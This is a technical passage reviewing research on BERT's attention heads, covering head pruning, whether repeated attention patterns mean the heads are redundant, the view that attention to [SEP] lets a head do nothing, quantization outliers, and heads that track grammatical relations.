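To remove heads across the whole model, Michel and colleagues needed a way to rank them. They multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, equal to 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and calculated how sensitive the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ (its error on the task) is to that switch:

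$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

The average is over examples $x$. The absolute value keeps examples where the head helps from cancelling those where it hurts. The score measures the effect of reducing a head's output slightly, so it only approximates the effect of removing the head. Even so, it gave a better pruning order than the measured effects of removing each head alone.

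When heads were removed in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest-scoring, BERT could lose about 40% of them, or 58 of 144, before its accuracy on MNLI fell noticeably. For the translation model the limit was 20%. BERT could lose more heads on smaller tasks, about 60% on SST-2 and 50% on MRPC and on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Performance dropped sharply beyond these points.

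The results for single layers and for the whole model are consistent only if heads in different layers can partly substitute for one another. If layers were independent, cutting every layer to its best head would remove 132 heads (92%) and should lower accuracy by about 3.3 points, the sum of the separate changes. But accuracy dropped sharply once more than 40% of heads were removed. The ranking may not have identified the best heads to keep, but Michel and colleagues concluded that neither model could be reduced to one head in every layer without retraining or a large loss of performance.

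Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) cites the 2019 finding that one head per layer is often enough, but does not mention that this applied to one layer at a time. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits Michel and colleagues with removing 70–90% of BERT's heads with minimal loss, well above the 40–60% they reported. A cut in that range lowered accuracy from 96.82% to 90.08% in *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), whose parameter counts correspond to removing 117 of BERT's 144 heads, or 81%.

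### Removing heads from translation models

The largest cuts in attention heads in 2019 were in models other than BERT. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied translation from English into Russian, German and French, using Transformers whose encoders had six layers of eight heads each. Its pruning experiments used English-to-Russian translation.

Before pruning, they looked for heads with a recognisable role. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, which in practice meant the previous or next token. They called it syntactic if it picked out a grammatical relation, such as verb and object, at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the relation's most common distance. Every model also had one first-layer head that attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

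They then attached a gate $g_i$ to each head, multiplied the head's output by it, and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. A plain count of open gates has no usable gradient, so each gate takes random values between 0 and 1 during training, which gives the penalty one. The gates ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed. Because training continued, the remaining heads could adapt to the removal of the others, which Michel and colleagues' test did not allow. The decoder's weights stayed fixed so that it could not compensate for the missing encoder heads.

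On one data set, Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads with a loss of 0.15 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. On a collection of film subtitles, they removed 44 of 48 with a loss of 0.25 points. They removed a much larger share of heads than Michel and colleagues did, though the different models and continued training make a direct comparison difficult.

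Pruning removed the specialised heads last. With 17 heads left, the encoder still had heads for every role the researchers had identified. With fewer, positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. A head can therefore take over another's work if training allows it, which supports the idea that the full model has spare capacity.

But a model may benefit from more heads during training than it needs afterwards. When Voita and colleagues pruned the decoder as well, reducing the whole model from 144 heads to 26, the score fell from 29.6 to 28.90. A model trained from scratch with the same 26-head layout reached only 28.41. In a smaller translation model, Michel and colleagues found that most heads were about equally important in the first two epochs (passes through the training data), and that a group of unimportant heads had formed by the tenth.

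### The inference from repetition to surplus

The argument that begins with the attention maps has three premises:

1. Many of BERT's heads produce maps of the same few types.
2. Heads that produce the same type of map do the same work.
3. A model needs only one head, or a few, for each kind of work.

Rogers and colleagues reason that BERT has more heads than it needs because many heads learn the same patterns, which they say explains why pruning them has little impact. They also take the similarity of heads within a layer to explain why Michel and colleagues could reduce most layers to one head.

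The second premise is the weakest. The five types describe the shapes of attention maps, and heads that attend to different tokens can share a shape. Previous-word and next-word heads both produce diagonal maps, while heads that attend to [CLS] and heads that attend to [SEP] both produce vertical ones. Even heads with identical maps can produce different outputs.

The pruning results give this premise little support. In Voita and colleagues' models, positional heads were among the last to be pruned, even though diagonal maps are among the most repeated. If a common pattern marked a head as dispensable, they should have been among the first. For BERT itself, Prasanna and colleagues later applied the same five types to heads that survived pruning in every run, and found a correlation of only 0.015 between surviving and having a heterogeneous map. None of the 2019 studies tested whether the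 heads a model could spare were the ones that closely resembled other heads.

The third premise also needs care, because the outputs of a layer's heads add up. If twelve heads were exact duplicates, zeroing eleven of them would cut their combined contribution to a twelfth, which could do considerable harm unless someone scaled up the remaining head's output. Duplication therefore doesn't by itself explain why Michel and colleagues could remove heads with so little loss in performance. The heads they removed may have contributed little, or later parts of the model may have compensated for their removal.

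The conclusion can hold without the second premise. Michel and colleagues did not use attention patterns, and their results support a surplus of perhaps 40% of BERT's heads on MNLI after training. The size of the surplus probably depends on how many different things the heads must detect for a task. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports that in a simplified mathematical model with $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features, about $H - F$ heads could be removed without significant loss.

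Researchers still draw this inference from patterns in newer models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most heads in Google's Gemma-3-4B attend either to the first token of the text or along the diagonal, where each token attends to itself. The paper suggests that the diagonal heads are redundant because they bring in nothing from the surrounding words. These heads add no context, but they can still change each token's own vector and therefore what later layers receive.

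## The view that attention to [SEP] lets a head do nothing

Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to [SEP] works as a no-op, with a token attending there when the head's usual function does not apply to it. The softmax makes every token attend to something, so a head can leave a token's vector almost unchanged only if the vector it draws from the attended tokens is close to zero. [SEP] is present in every input, so it is always available for this purpose. A head that adds nothing on one passage may be essential on another, so heavy attention to [SEP] doesn't necessarily mean that BERT has too many heads.

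This view holds only if tokens attend to [SEP] mainly when the head has nothing else to pick out, and the head then takes very little from [SEP]. Researchers have tested the second condition far more thoroughly than the first.

### Three observations from 2019

Clark and colleagues first considered a different explanation, that [SEP] collects information about its segment for other heads to read. They doubted this because a token that collects information should attend widely across the segment, but [SEP] tokens give more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. However, that figure is an average across heads. If [SEP] tokens gave 98% of their attention to [SEP] in eleven of a layer's heads and none in the twelfth, the average would still be about 90%, and the twelfth head could still collect information from the whole passage.

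Their next piece of evidence is head 8-10, in which direct objects attend to their verbs and words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. In *the dog chased the cat*, for example, *cat* should attend to *chased*, and both instances of *the* should attend to [SEP]. Of the three observations, only this one concerns when heads attend to [SEP], and it comes from reading example maps, without a count of how often the rule holds. The maps would look the same if the head read a stored summary from [SEP] whenever a word was not an object.

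Clark and colleagues then measured how sensitive BERT's loss on the masked-word task is to each attention weight, using the absolute value of the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention are very small. Clark and colleagues concluded that attending somewhat more or less to [SEP] makes little difference to BERT's output.

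### What a small gradient leaves open

*Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) points out that gradients in general describe only small changes around the weights a model already uses. Many heads give [SEP] more than half of their attention, so removing all of it would be a large change and could have a large effect even where the gradient is near zero.

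One remedy is to add up the gradients at many points between zero attention and the actual attention. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) does this for BERT models fine-tuned on particular tasks. In its example head, [SEP] receives large attention weights but contributes little to the model's decision. For that head, at least, the small effect isn't an artefact of measuring the gradient at a single point.

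The gradient also measures the effect of changing one weight alone, but the weights from one token must sum to 1. Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.01 for the weight on [SEP] and 0.5 for the weight on some word. Raising the [SEP] weight alone by 0.1 would change the loss by about 0.001. Moving 0.1 of weight from [SEP] to the word would change it by about 0.049, nearly fifty times as much. So the gradient for [SEP] can be small even if the head needs somewhere like [SEP] to put its attention, as the no-op hypothesis implies.

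Finally, the calculation covered only the masked-word task. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage follows another, and information held at [SEP] could matter for that prediction without affecting the masked-word loss.

### Measuring what a head takes from [SEP]

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the size of the contribution directly. Because multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, a head's output stays the same if the head multiplies each value vector by the output matrix before averaging instead of afterwards:

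$$y_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

The vector $f(x_j)$ is what token $j$ would contribute if it received all the attention. Its actual contribution is $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and the length of that vector, its norm, is the weight times the norm of $f(x_j)$. A norm-based analysis compares these lengths. Suppose that a head attends to only two tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Norm of f(x) | Norm of contribution |
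|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| dogs | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 |

An attention map would show a head fixed on [SEP], yet *dogs* contributes more than twice as much.

The formula also accounts for one way in which Clark and colleagues could have found small gradients. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output $y_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

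This product is small when $f(x_j)$ is short, when $f(x_j)$ is long but points in a direction that does not affect the loss, or when the loss barely depends on the head. Measuring the norm of $f(x_j)$ distinguishes the first case from the other two.

Kobayashi and colleagues analysed 992 of the Wikipedia segments from the 2019 study and found the same concentration of attention weight on [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas. However, the contributions from these tokens generally had small norms. The two measures can differ this much because the norm of $f(x)$ varies within a head, typically by about 22% either side of its mean. In the head with the greatest relative spread, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

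They then used a rank correlation to test whether large weights go with short vectors. The correlation is −1 if the largest weight always goes with the shortest vector, the next largest with the next shortest, and so on.

| Attended token | Rank correlation of weight with norm |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

For [SEP], the attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ largely offset each other, while for ordinary words they are almost unrelated. Within one head and one passage, a given [SEP] has the same $f(x)$ whichever token attends to it, so the correlation comes from differences between heads, between passages and between the two [SEP] tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues' averages for each head also show that, in most heads, a high weight on [SEP] goes with a short vector and a low weight with a long one. A head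 that relies heavily on [SEP] has evidently learned value and output matrices that shrink the [SEP] vector to nearly zero.

Word frequency may partly explain this cancellation. Across the vocabulary, rarer words have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and norm. The correlation is still 0.69 when special tokens and punctuation are excluded. Full stops and commas are the second and third most common tokens in BERT's training data, and [SEP] is the 28th. BERT seems to reduce the contribution of common tokens in general, including [SEP], and these tokens are usually the least informative.

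These results are good evidence that [SEP] contributes little to the heads' outputs, though a norm does not measure importance because it ignores direction. Two contributions of length 0.2 can reinforce or cancel each other, and a short vector in the right direction could still change a prediction.

"Little" also needs a standard of comparison, because the layer adds the heads' outputs to a vector that is already there. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, included that existing vector and the rescaling that follows. For each token they calculated

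$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from the token itself} \rVert}$$

Calculated from attention weights alone, this ratio would be 97.1% for BERT-base. The full calculation gives an average of 18.8%, with individual values from 1.3% to 61.3%. The twelve heads of a layer together therefore change a token's vector modestly. When one head takes almost nothing from [SEP], the addition step carries the token's vector forward, so no head has to copy it.

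### Whether [SEP] stores context

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) defend the explanation that Clark and colleagues rejected. They argue that [SEP] stores general context, and that heads attending to it in the middle layers are gathering information from the whole input. By those layers, the vector at [SEP] has already been processed several times and may represent more than a separator.

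Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, estimates how much each token in the original input affects a head's output. For the output $o_i$ that a head produces for token $i$, the share of input token $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial o_i / \partial e_j \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial o_i / \partial e_k \rVert}$$

where $e_j$ is the vector of token $j$ at the start of the model. The numerator measures how much the output would move if that vector changed slightly. Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 1.

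Pascual and colleagues applied this to 1,800 examples from MNLI, each at most 64 tokens long. To check the method, they first traced each head's output back only as far as the vectors entering its own layer. The correlation between the shares and the attention weights was above 0.85 in 90% of heads. When they traced the outputs back to the original input, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. In the examples they inspected, heads with vertical maps, which attend mostly to [SEP] and [CLS], drew on tokens throughout the input.

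The good match within a layer can be explained by how the method calculates shares. If the attention weights stay fixed, a head's output is a sum of terms $\alpha_{ij}(x_j W^V + b^V)$, and the derivative of each term with respect to $x_j$ is $\alpha_{ij} W^V$. The matrix $W^V$ is the same for every token, so it cancels when the derivatives are converted to shares, leaving only the attention weight. (The full gradient also includes the effect of $x_j$ on the weights, so the match isn't perfect.) Kobayashi and colleagues object to the method because, like an attention map, it ignores the size of the value vector.

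A one-number example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a head turns an input $x$ into the value $x - 5$, and [SEP] has $x = 5$. The value is 0, so the head adds nothing, and a norm-based analysis gives a contribution of 0. The derivative is 1, the same as for any other token, so the gradient method gives [SEP] a share proportional to its attention weight and cannot detect the cancellation that the no-op hypothesis depends on.

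Dividing by the total also hides how large a head's output is. The shares add up to 1 even when the output is almost zero, so if that tiny output contains traces of the whole passage, the method will make the head appear to gather context. Pascual and colleagues' result describes where a head's output comes from, not its size, which the norm measures.

Other evidence suggests that [SEP] can hold context. In *Table Search Using a Deep Contextualized Language Model*, Chen, Trabelsi and colleagues (2020) cite a finding by Ma and colleagues that predictions based on the final vector of [SEP] are comparable to those based on [CLS]. That would be impossible if the [SEP] vector were the same for every passage. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large to match search queries with tables, using inputs with many [SEP] tokens. They found that last-layer [SEP] vectors were closer to the query's vectors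 than the [CLS] vector was, and took this as a sign that [SEP] may capture more about the query.

They also found that the [SEP] tokens in an example input became nearly identical in the higher layers. The lowest cosine similarity between any two rose from 0.78 in the first layer to almost 1. This counts against the idea that each [SEP] stores a summary of its own segment, though all of them could hold the same information about the whole input. Cosine similarity can be misleadingly high, however, when two vectors share a few very large entries. For example, two vectors of 1,024 entries that share one entry of 100 have a similarity of about 0.91 even if their other entries are unrelated, with a typical size of 1.

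Both views can therefore be right. The vector at [SEP] may contain a good deal of context, while most heads that attend to it extract very little. A few heads with longer [SEP] vectors could use that context, but they would not show up in averages over heads. Researchers could test this by replacing the [SEP] vector in a middle layer with one from an unrelated passage and checking whether BERT's predictions change. Until someone does, the norms favour the no-op account for the typical [SEP]-focused head, and the case for storage as a general explanation is weak. Rogers and colleagues, reviewing the early evidence in 2020, considered the functions of the special tokens "not yet well understood".

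### How doing nothing leads to extreme values

More evidence came from engineers who wanted to make BERT smaller. Quantization stores each of a model's numbers at lower precision, for example in eight bits, which allows 256 levels. The levels have to cover the whole range of values. If nearly all values lie between −1 and 1 but one is 60, the levels are about 0.24 apart, and only eight or nine of them fall between −1 and 1.

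Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, found that storing only BERT's parameters in eight bits did not lower its average GLUE score, which was 83.23 compared with 83.06 at full precision. Also storing the activations, the numbers computed as the model runs, in eight bits lowered the score to 71.03 and cut MNLI accuracy from 84.91% to 50.31%. Most of the loss came from the vectors after the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. With only the activations in eight bits, MNLI accuracy was 42.67%, and keeping those vectors at full precision raised it to 82.56%.

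The damage came from a few extreme values, or outliers, which occurred in only a few of the 768 entries and tended to be at [SEP]. Bondarenko and colleagues then found that most tokens in head 11-6, which is in a layer with strong outliers, attended to [SEP] because of only a few entries in the queries and keys. They suggested that the outliers help direct attention to [SEP].

In *Quantizable Transformers*, the same three researchers explained why outliers would be needed. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in layers 10 and 11. Over 97% of these outliers were at [SEP], full stops or commas, and all were in seven entries of the token vectors. They also examined attention heads that put nearly all their weight on these delimiters. The delimiters' value vectors were small, so the product of the weights and values was close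 to zero, as the no-op hypothesis predicts. In other cases, the head gave some weight to other tokens and so updated only part of the passage.

(The paper matches each outlier entry to one head by dividing the 768 entries into twelve blocks of 64. That matching is doubtful, because every head's matrices read the whole token vector. The maps themselves do not depend on it.)

They attribute the outliers to heads that leave a token unchanged. To do this, a head puts nearly all its weight on delimiters with small values, which requires a large gap between their scores and those of other tokens. The scores are computed from token vectors that the previous layer has already normalised by subtracting the mean of their entries and dividing by the standard deviation. For an entry to be large after normalisation, it must be very large beforehand.

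Normalisation severely limits how large an outlier can be. Suppose that 767 entries of a vector have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the last entry is 20. Normalisation reduces that entry to about 16. If the last entry were 100 instead, the result would be only about 27, and no starting value can give more than 27.7 before learned factors rescale the entries. The softmax never produces an exact zero, so its gradient never quite disappears, and continued training pushes the outliers further up.

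### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If this account is right and BERT develops outliers because its heads cannot produce zeros, a version whose heads can produce zeros should not develop them. Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch with each of two changes to the attention formula.

The clipped softmax stretches the ordinary weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off whatever falls outside:

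$$\text{clipped softmax}(s) = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\cdot \text{softmax}(s) + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\; \gamma \le 0$$

The best quantized BERT used $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.025$. With these values, an ordinary weight of 0.9 becomes 0.8975. Any weight below 1/41 (0.025/1.025) becomes exactly 0 and no longer sends back a gradient that would enlarge the outliers.

The clipped weights do not have to sum to 1. If a token spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens, each weight is 0.0078 before clipping, so all of them are clipped to zero and the head outputs exactly zero. The head can do this without [SEP] or a large gap between scores. However, it can no longer average evenly over 41 or more tokens, which is roughly what the broad heads in BERT's first layer do.

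Gated attention keeps the softmax and multiplies the head's output for each token by a gate:

$$\text{output}_i = \text{sigmoid}\big(G(x_i)\big)\cdot \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

$G$ is a small learned network, separate for each head, and a sigmoid function converts its output into a gate value between 0 and 1. If $G(x_i)$ is −6.9, the gate is about 0.001 and the head adds almost nothing for that token, regardless of where it attends. The simplest version increases the number of parameters by less than 0.009%.

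The researchers measured performance by perplexity on the masked-word task, which is roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is choosing, so lower is better. The results are averages over two training runs:

| BERT-base version | Perplexity | Largest activation | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
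| Gated attention | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |

Both changes removed most of the outliers, and quantization then did little harm. The improvement came from letting heads give a token exactly zero weight. When the settings allowed exact zeros but not exact ones ($\gamma = -0.03$, $\zeta = 1$), the largest activation was 20. When they allowed exact ones but not exact zeros ($\gamma = 0$, $\zeta = 1.03$), it was 741, about the same as in ordinary BERT.

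This is the strongest support for the idea that BERT's heads need a way to do nothing, because the researchers changed the mechanism and observed the consequence. It is weaker evidence about [SEP] itself. If heads attend to [SEP] only as a way to do nothing, a gate should make much of that attention unnecessary. Bondarenko and colleagues show example maps of the new attention patterns, in which heads still leave some tokens nearly unchanged, but the average share of attention to [SEP] across all heads would test this better. They also trained on the masked-word task alone, with inputs of at most 128 tokens. The ordinary version still developed outliers, so outliers don't require the next-sentence task.

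The small gains in ordinary perplexity may not hold up. Bondarenko and colleagues were cautious about them, and *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) warns that removing outliers can make BERT worse at 16-bit precision. That study trained small, base and large BERT models with the clipped softmax and with a variant adjusted for sequence length. Both methods considerably improved the quantized small and base models. For BERT-large, the ordinary softmax performed closer to the modified ones after quantization, so the quantization problem doesn't simply grow with model size.

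### Outlier entries and delimiter attention

The experiments with the modified softmax removed outliers by changing how BERT trains. Researchers can also remove them from a trained model to see how its attention changes. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, did this for two entries of BERT-base's token vectors, numbers 308 and 381. Both are among the seven that *Quantizable Transformers* later listed. In each of the twelve layers, they zeroed the two normalisation parameters that control each entry, changing 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters in total.

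Removing the two entries lowered average accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 58.4% over five fine-tuned models. Removing two random entries in the same way had no effect. In the attention maps of layer 10 for one example, the vertical stripes disappeared and the diagonal ones remained. Over 1,500 text sequences, tokens with larger values in the two entries generally drew more attention from other tokens, though the relationship reversed in some of the first and last layers. For random entries, the correlation was about zero.

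Even if attention to [SEP] does nothing, the softmax could explain why removing the two entries that appear to cause it does so much damage. Attention that can no longer go to [SEP] has to go to other tokens, whose value vectors are longer, so heads that would have added nothing now add an unwanted mixture of words. Puccetti and colleagues similarly suggest that performance drops because the model can no longer focus on the special tokens, but they leave this as a hypothesis. Removing the entries also made BERT predict common words too often and rare words too seldom, so the loss of accuracy may have little to do with attention.

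As for where the outliers come from, several researchers suspect word frequency. *Outlier Suppression* (2022) found that entries 308 and 381 were large for almost all tokens in a fine-tuned BERT, and larger still for [SEP], [CLS] and full stops, and attributed the difference between tokens to how often they occur in pre-training. Puccetti and colleagues tested the idea by training three copies of a smaller BERT from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. They then removed each model's outlier entries one at a time. The last column gives the result for the most damaging one:

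| Training text | MNLI accuracy | Accuracy without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| One [SEP] per 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| [SEP] after every sentence, many common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Making [SEP] about ten times rarer did not weaken the outlier. The loss from removing it grew from 12.7 points to 31.8, perhaps because this model had only one important outlier and depended on it more. Replacing common words almost eliminated the effect. This suggests that the effect comes from the uneven frequencies of words in general, and that [SEP] contributes as one of many common tokens. It also fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that common words have short vectors. But the altered text also produced a worse model, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may be smaller because a weaker model has less performance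 to lose.

Chance in training determines which entries hold the outliers. In a BERT-base that other researchers had trained from different starting weights, the outliers were in entries 218 and 674. BERT also doesn't seem to depend on them permanently. Puccetti and colleagues note that when Kovaleva and colleagues had earlier removed the outliers before fine-tuning instead of afterwards, the model recovered completely.

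## The view that heads with similar patterns do different work

An attention map doesn't show a head's value and output matrices, so two heads can attend to exactly the same tokens and still pass on different information about them. If those matrices vary enough between heads, the repeated patterns in BERT are weak evidence of how many different functions its heads perform.

Small differences between attention maps may also matter. Two heads may both attend to [SEP] from most tokens but differ on the few tokens where they do something useful. Most of the evidence from BERT concerns such differences, while direct tests of what heads output come mainly from newer models.

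### Identical maps with different outputs

Leaving aside the constants, a head's value and output matrices act as a single matrix, $M = W^V W^O$. The head averages the token vectors with its attention weights and multiplies the average by $M$. If heads A and B have the same weights, their outputs for token $i$ differ by

$$y_i^A - y_i^B = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j\Big)\,(M_A - M_B)$$

The average in the first pair of brackets is the same for both heads, so any difference comes from $M$.

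Suppose that token vectors have only two entries, one for whether a word is plural and one for how closely it relates to animals. Let *dogs* be (1, 2) and *bark* be (0, 1). For the token *bark*, both heads give 0.8 of their weight to *dogs* and 0.2 to *bark* itself, so both start from the average (0.8, 1.8). Their matrices are

$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

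Head A outputs (0.8, 0) and head B outputs (0, 1.8). The two attention maps are identical, but the outputs are orthogonal because their dot product is 0. A later layer that checks whether the verb agrees with a plural subject can use only A's output. Removing A would lose information that B could not replace.

Each layer of BERT-base has twelve heads, and each head can write in at most 64 of the 768 available directions. Since 12 × 64 = 768, the heads could in principle write in entirely separate directions, but whether they do has to be tested.

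Two heads that both act as a no-op for a token are an exception, because they can do different work only on tokens for which they are active.

### Heads for particular grammatical relations

Clark and colleagues tested whether individual heads follow grammar by treating each one as a simple classifier. They used Wall Street Journal text in which linguists had linked each word to the word it depends on, its parent. In *chased the cat*, the parent of *the* is *cat* and the parent of *cat* is *chased*. A head's prediction for a given word was the other word that received the most attention from that word. The researchers tried every head in both directions, from word to parent and from parent to word.

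They compared the best head for each relation with the best fixed-offset rule, which always picks the word at a set distance. The last column below shows how much lower the head's error rate is than the rule's.

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed offset | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object to verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% | 78% |
| Determiner to noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% | 88% |
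| Preposition to its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% | 64% |
| Particle to verb (*give up*) | 6-7 | 99.1% | 91.4% | 90% |
| Subject to verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% | 24% |
| Noun modifier to noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% | 1% |

The baseline matters because grammatical partners are often neighbours. In *stock market*, the modifier *stock* comes right before its noun, and a rule that always picks the next word is right for 70.2% of noun modifiers without using any grammar. Head 4-10's accuracy of 70.4% is therefore no evidence that it has learned grammar. Direct objects are a better test, since articles and adjectives often separate them from their verbs. The best fixed rule, which picks the word two places to the left, finds the verb for only 40.0% of direct objects.

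Matching the baseline doesn't prove that a head works by position, either. Head 4-10 and the next-word rule could be right about partly different words, with as few as 41% in common. Head 4-10 is also the best head for passive auxiliaries, such as *was* in *was quickly sold*, where it reaches 82.5% and the next-word rule reaches 40.5%.

Heads 8-2, 8-10 and 8-11 are in the same layer as 8-1, the best head for linking a clause to the verb that governs it (48.8% against a 12.4% baseline). In layer 8, [SEP] receives more than half of the attention, so these heads could easily look alike on average. Two heads that agreed perfectly on 90% of tokens and had nothing in common on the other 10% would have an average divergence of only 0.1 bits, even if that 10% were the determiners that one of them handles. These four heads are the best evidence within BERT that heads with similar average patterns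 can have different roles, although Clark and colleagues do not report the divergences between them.

The scoring ignored attention to [CLS] and [SEP]. The researchers note that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads, though it might seem to favor heads that put most of their weight on those tokens. When a word has the relation that a head tracks, the head usually gives more weight to the other word in that relation than to a special token.

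A head's high accuracy on a relation doesn't show that BERT relies on that relation. Clark and colleagues make this point, and they count the head's ability to track the relation as something the model has learned, even if a particular task doesn't use it.

### Coreference and whole sentences

One head also does well at coreference, the task of linking expressions that refer to the same thing, such as *Marie Curie* and a later *she*. Attending to neighbouring words rarely solves this task. Clark and colleagues counted how often a head's strongest attention from one mention went to an earlier mention of the same thing. Head 5-4 was right 65% of the time. Picking the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A rule-based system that also checks number, gender and person reached 69%.

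The head beat word matching by the most on mentions built around common nouns (58% against 40%), perhaps because it can match synonyms. But much of its 65% overall accuracy may come from attending to repeated words, which a much simpler mechanism could do.

No head did well at grammar as a whole. The best, 7-6, found the parent of 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. To find out what the heads contain jointly, Clark and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the attention maps while BERT itself stays fixed. It estimates the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$ from the attention between them in both directions:

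$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, \alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^k_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$, and the probe learns only the 288 numbers $w_k$ and $u_k$. A second version lets these numbers depend on the two words, using pretrained word vectors from outside BERT. For *the* and *cat*, this version can give the most weight to the determiner head 8-11.

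| Input to the classifier | Words given the correct parent |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 61% |
| Attention and word vectors | 77% |
| Word vectors and distances, without BERT | 58% |
| Word vectors and attention from a mostly random BERT | 30% |

The rise from 34.5% for one head to 61% for a weighted combination suggests that different heads contribute different information, since combining copies of one head would add little. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probe was trained for the task and the single heads were not. The 61% is also not impressive on its own, since word vectors and distances reach 58% without BERT. The 77% is more persuasive, and the poor result with random weights indicates that this score depends on what BERT learned.

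Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*. They examined BERT-large and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer on more text, and they counted a link as correct in either direction. In uncased BERT-large, the best head for direct objects scored 86.4%, compared with 40.5% for a positional rule, and the best head for subjects scored 60.7%, compared with 40.4%. The gain was small for adjectives (84.0% against 78.7%) and adverbs (62.6% against 57.6%). These figures largely agree with those for BERT-base.

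Htut and colleagues found little evidence that individual heads capture the grammatical structure of whole sentences. For each head, they built the tree that connected all the words in a sentence with the greatest total attention. The best trees were only slightly more accurate than a chain in which each word attaches to the one on its right, even though their method used the correct root of each sentence and the chain did not. They concluded that attention weights may not reveal much of the grammar that BERT is known to learn.

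If heads divide the work, a head that handles one relation should do badly at parsing whole sentences, as Htut and colleagues found. They analysed heads one at a time, so they could not detect information spread across several. Clark and colleagues' probe could detect such information. It scored 77%, close to the roughly 80% that another probe had obtained from BERT's token vectors, though the two scores are not directly comparable. Both studies found specialised heads, and their disagreement is mainly about how much grammar the attention maps contain jointly.

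### Information that a map leaves out

A positional head looks like the simplest kind because its attention map shows only an offset. *exBERT* examined what one such head, the next-token head 3-1, passes on. The tool took the head's output for *of* in "the din of her city" and searched an annotated copy of a Wizard of Oz book for the 50 most similar outputs of the same head.

The head attended to the next word every time. The matches also tended to have a preposition in the position of *of*, followed by a possessive such as *his* or *its*. The output therefore reflected the words' part of speech and grammatical role as well as their distance. The head could get information about the preposition from the next word's vector, which two layers had already mixed with its surroundings.

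This search shows that "attends to the next token" is not a full description of what a head does. It doesn't establish that two next-token heads carry different information, because it was a single search with one starting word, and any head that copies its neighbour's vector will carry some information about that neighbour.

*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) compared the output vectors of several heads in BERT-base. In the last layer, nearly all heads had similar attention maps, with dark columns at full stops and commas. For each head, the researchers computed the dot product of its output vectors for every pair of the 128 tokens and looked for the pairs with the highest values. One head matched repetitions of a word across the whole text, such as *airport* at positions 1 and 109. The others mostly linked tokens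 closer together, and each tended to centre on a different word of the passage.

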